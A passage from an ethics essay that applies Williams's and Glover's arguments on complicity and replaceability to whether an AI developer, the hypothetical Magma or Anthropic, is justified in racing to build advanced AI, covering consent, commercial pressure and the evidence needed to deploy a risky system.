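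A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much well-being they produce, would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong and traced it to a doctrine of negative responsibility, which holds that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, it doesn't matter in itself whether George or the zealous chemist develops a weapon. Williams objected that George may have built his life around his opposition to these weapons, so it shouldn't be counted as just one more preference. If he must give up that commitment whenever other people's plans make it useful to do so, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and he loses his integrity in the literal sense.

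Williams did not think this consideration always outweighs others. In a second case, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain tells a visitor, Jim, that if he shoots one of them, the other nineteen will go free. Williams supposed that Jim should probably accept, though he denied that this was obvious.

Supporters of the building claim could say that Magma is more like Jim because so many lives are at stake. In a world of eight billion people, cutting the chance of human extinction by two percentage points saves 160 million lives on average. Compared with that, a company's wish to avoid doing wrong itself can look self-indulgent.

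### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover (1975) made a similar charge against Williams in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*. Glover argued that people who refuse in order to stay pure may leave others to suffer the consequences, and that we can admire their character and still think they chose wrongly. He also denied that people lose their integrity when they set aside a strong moral feeling. Someone revolted by animal experiments might consider their medical value and decide that the first reaction was excessive.

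According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College lecture notes on the essay, Glover held that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but he thought people who use this excuse often overlook some consequences. A scientist who takes the weapons job gives up the chance to do more useful research, which the other candidates might never have chosen. Taking the job also makes weapons research more respectable among colleagues. Refusing on principle discredits it a little and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job in order to work slowly has to pretend every day, and Glover warned that the dishonesty could spread to the rest of their life.

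Other people may also respond to how many have already joined in. Glover called this a spiral. For example, a party that loses votes looks less likely to win, so it loses more at the next election. AI companies can start a spiral too if each new entrant persuades the next that the race is inevitable.

Glover also rejected the idea that a contribution can be too small to count. He imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have 100 beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each has clearly harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, ten companies might each bring dangerous AI forward by three days. Each could call its own effect negligible, but together they would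 leave the world with a month less to prepare.

These considerations don't always defeat the excuse. Glover allowed that an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no other prospects might be right to take the job. He thought a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, but that most people attract far less interest. Jacob Coxon's resignation is a striking exception, since people viewed his first post nearly 150 million times, according to Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*

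*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers whether a company could justify mistreating emulated human minds because its competitors would. It objects that the excuse is self-fulfilling, since the competition would ease if no company acted on it. Glover would not have thought this enough to settle what one company should do. He rejected asking "what if everyone did that?" without considering how others will really behave. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed by one that had kept its weapons.

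### Where a developer differs from George

If George takes the job, the zealous chemist doesn't get it, and the research slows down. Anthropic is an additional laboratory, so OpenAI keeps training its own models, and Anthropic has to work about as fast as the others to stay at the frontier. METR's estimate that Anthropic has nearly doubled its pace makes the difference between the two cases larger. A closer comparison would be a George who disapproves of the weapons but becomes one of the world's most productive weapons chemists, while his rivals study his results.

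A well-known defence of taking controversial jobs fits Magma poorly for the same reason. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) argues that it can be better to take such a job and give away much of the salary if a replacement would do at least as much harm. One of its examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. He also deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. A frontier developer can spend its profits on good causes, as Schindler did, but it can't stay at the frontier for long if it is deliberately inefficient.

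MacAskill recognises that people in lucrative jobs may lose their ideals. He suggests that they declare their intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing, or even bind themselves legally. Anthropic made such a public declaration when it promised to pause, but the embarrassment did not stop the company from dropping the promise.

An engineer at Magma is more like George than Magma is, because the engineer fills a single post that someone else could take. But this excuse is weakest for the most sought-after engineers. Karpf writes that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. Companies would be unlikely to offer that much if they could easily find someone as good, so if one of these engineers refused, the work would probably slow.

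Williams also admitted that his examples are simplified. They restrict what the person can do and begin after the person is already in trouble. Neither simplification fits Anthropic, which could use its money and staff in other ways and has helped create the race it now cites as a reason to continue. Williams thought George was too obscure to set a precedent, but Anthropic could set one because other companies, investors and governments watch what it does.

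### What people would agree to

Jim's captives understand their situation and beg him to accept. Nobody has asked the people whom AI companies are endangering whether they want the companies to build advanced AI. A defender of the building claim could reply that these people would agree if they understood the choice. MacAskill makes this argument about an engineer at an oil company who causes no more pollution than whoever would otherwise have the job, and gives much of her salary to charity. He argues that even the people most vulnerable to climate change should want her to take the job, because it harms none of them and may help some. If Magma cuts everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe from 20% to 18%, everyone seems to have a similar reason to approve.

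But the captive whom Jim shoots would have died anyway, whereas Magma might destroy a world that its rivals would have left intact. In the earlier example, where competition raises everyone's risk by a fifth, Magma's system accounts for six points of the 18% risk and its rivals' systems for 12. Magma therefore removes eight points of other developers' risk and adds six of its own, which a strict consequentialist would count as a gain of two points. Many people, however, think that causing a harm counts for more than preventing an equal one. MacAskill notes that on such views it doesn't seem right to kill 100 civilians, even as a side effect, to save 101 others. If causing harm counts for over a third more than preventing it, Magma should stay out even though entering would lower the total risk.

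People might also reject both options. Unlike the captives, who can't make the captain go away, the public could ask governments to restrain both Magma and its rivals. Those who accepted some risk would disagree about how much. A person with an incurable disease might accept more danger for faster medical progress than a healthy parent would. Magma can't determine whose preference should prevail by calculating the total risk.

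*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI companies and safety organisations have taken this decision away from the public. Engineers evaluate nuclear and other safety-critical systems against accepted limits on risk, but governments have not agreed on such limits for AI. According to the paper, the companies have set their own, citing an arms race and "speculative" existential risks. If those risks are real, the objection is stronger, because the companies are then risking everyone's life. Rendall and colleagues add that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers.

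The best reply is that if Magma quits, people would be left with the careless developer's 20% risk, which they didn't consent to either. Anyone killed as a result would gain nothing from Magma having quit. Lack of consent is therefore a reason for Magma to let a public authority decide, and to obey if the authority says no, but it is not a decisive reason to quit. Even permission from the U.S. government would not be consent from people in other countries, who would share the danger without having a vote.

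### Revenue and the share sale

In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Karpf argued that the company should not be trusted to set the pace. He accepted that Amodei believes his own warnings, and was willing to treat him as less bad than Altman or Musk. But he thought Amodei's concern clearly came second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also objected that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring competitors to do testing that Anthropic already does.

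Karpf expected the same conflict to affect the outside evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because governments require them to be there and can impose large fines. Evaluators at Anthropic lack that backing, and Karpf compared them to Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He predicted that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the person at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. Amodei's November proposal for compulsory evaluation partly answers this criticism, but a legal requirement would not remove the temptation of a much higher salary.

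Olson wrote before the sale that it could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. At that price, a safety delay that reduced the company's value by 5% would cost its shareholders $100 billion. Most of the people a catastrophe would kill own no shares, so they would face the danger without receiving any of the profits. The company would have a financial reason to keep building even if the argument about less careful developers were false, though this doesn't prove that its judgement is wrong.

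Anthropic can answer that commercial success pays for safety research and gives it influence. Olson quotes Amodei as wanting Anthropic to become "the preeminent company" so that it can "pull the ecosystem along with us". A company with no customers would struggle to pay for expensive experiments on frontier models. But Olson objects that Amodei doesn't explain how racing harder makes people safer, and that Anthropic doesn't seem to have many more safety staff than its rivals. The answer would be more convincing if Anthropic promised a fixed share of its revenue to safety work, so that people could see what they were getting in return for the risk.

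### A last resort

Karnofsky set a high bar for deploying a dangerous system because others are about to deploy a worse one, which he treated as a last resort. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* similarly recommends scepticism whenever someone proposes harming some people for the greater good, since people have justified many atrocities that way.

Arms sales give some idea of what a high bar could mean. Politicians often defend sales to oppressive regimes by saying that the victims would be no better off without them, which Christensen (2022), in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls the inconsequence argument. The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified* finds many of the usual defences weak and self-serving, but accepts that arming an oppressive regime can sometimes, though rarely, hold off a worse one. Its example is American aid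 to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, which helped the Red Army resist the Nazis. In that case the worse threat was certain, because German troops had already invaded, and the weapons went directly to the people fighting them.

Magma would need comparable evidence about a particular rival system, and the rival's poor safety record would not be enough. It would have to show that the rival was about to deploy the system and that independent testers had found it more dangerous than Magma's. It would also have to show that deploying its own system would stop the rival's or protect people from it, since otherwise Magma would be adding a second dangerous system to the first. Before deploying, Magma should warn governments, offer the rival its safety methods and ask the rival to wait.

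The difference in risk would have to be large as well. Suppose the testers' estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If they put the risk at 10% for Magma's system and 20% for the rival's, the true figures could be the reverse. To be sure that its own system was safer, Magma would need the testers to put the rival's above 40%. The gap would have to be wider still if deploying Magma's system would remove only part of the danger from the rival's.

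No developer has published evidence like this. Outsiders would have to test both companies' unreleased models to get it, and Olson reports that Anthropic recently refused to let a respected British AI security agency test its latest one. Anthropic also concedes in its policy that the least protected developers are not yet setting the pace.

Karnofsky's standard applies to deploying a dangerous system, but companies use the same reasoning much earlier, to justify each new training run. A training run may need less evidence if it poses less danger than deployment. But a company that applies the standard only at the last moment may already have helped create the emergency. Olson calls Anthropic's reasoning "unfalsifiable" and suggests that nothing could make the company stop. Amodei's promise to stop if AI can't be built safely doesn't specify what evidence would trigger it. Magma could meet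 Olson's objection by specifying such evidence before a training run and letting people with no stake in the company judge whether it has appeared.
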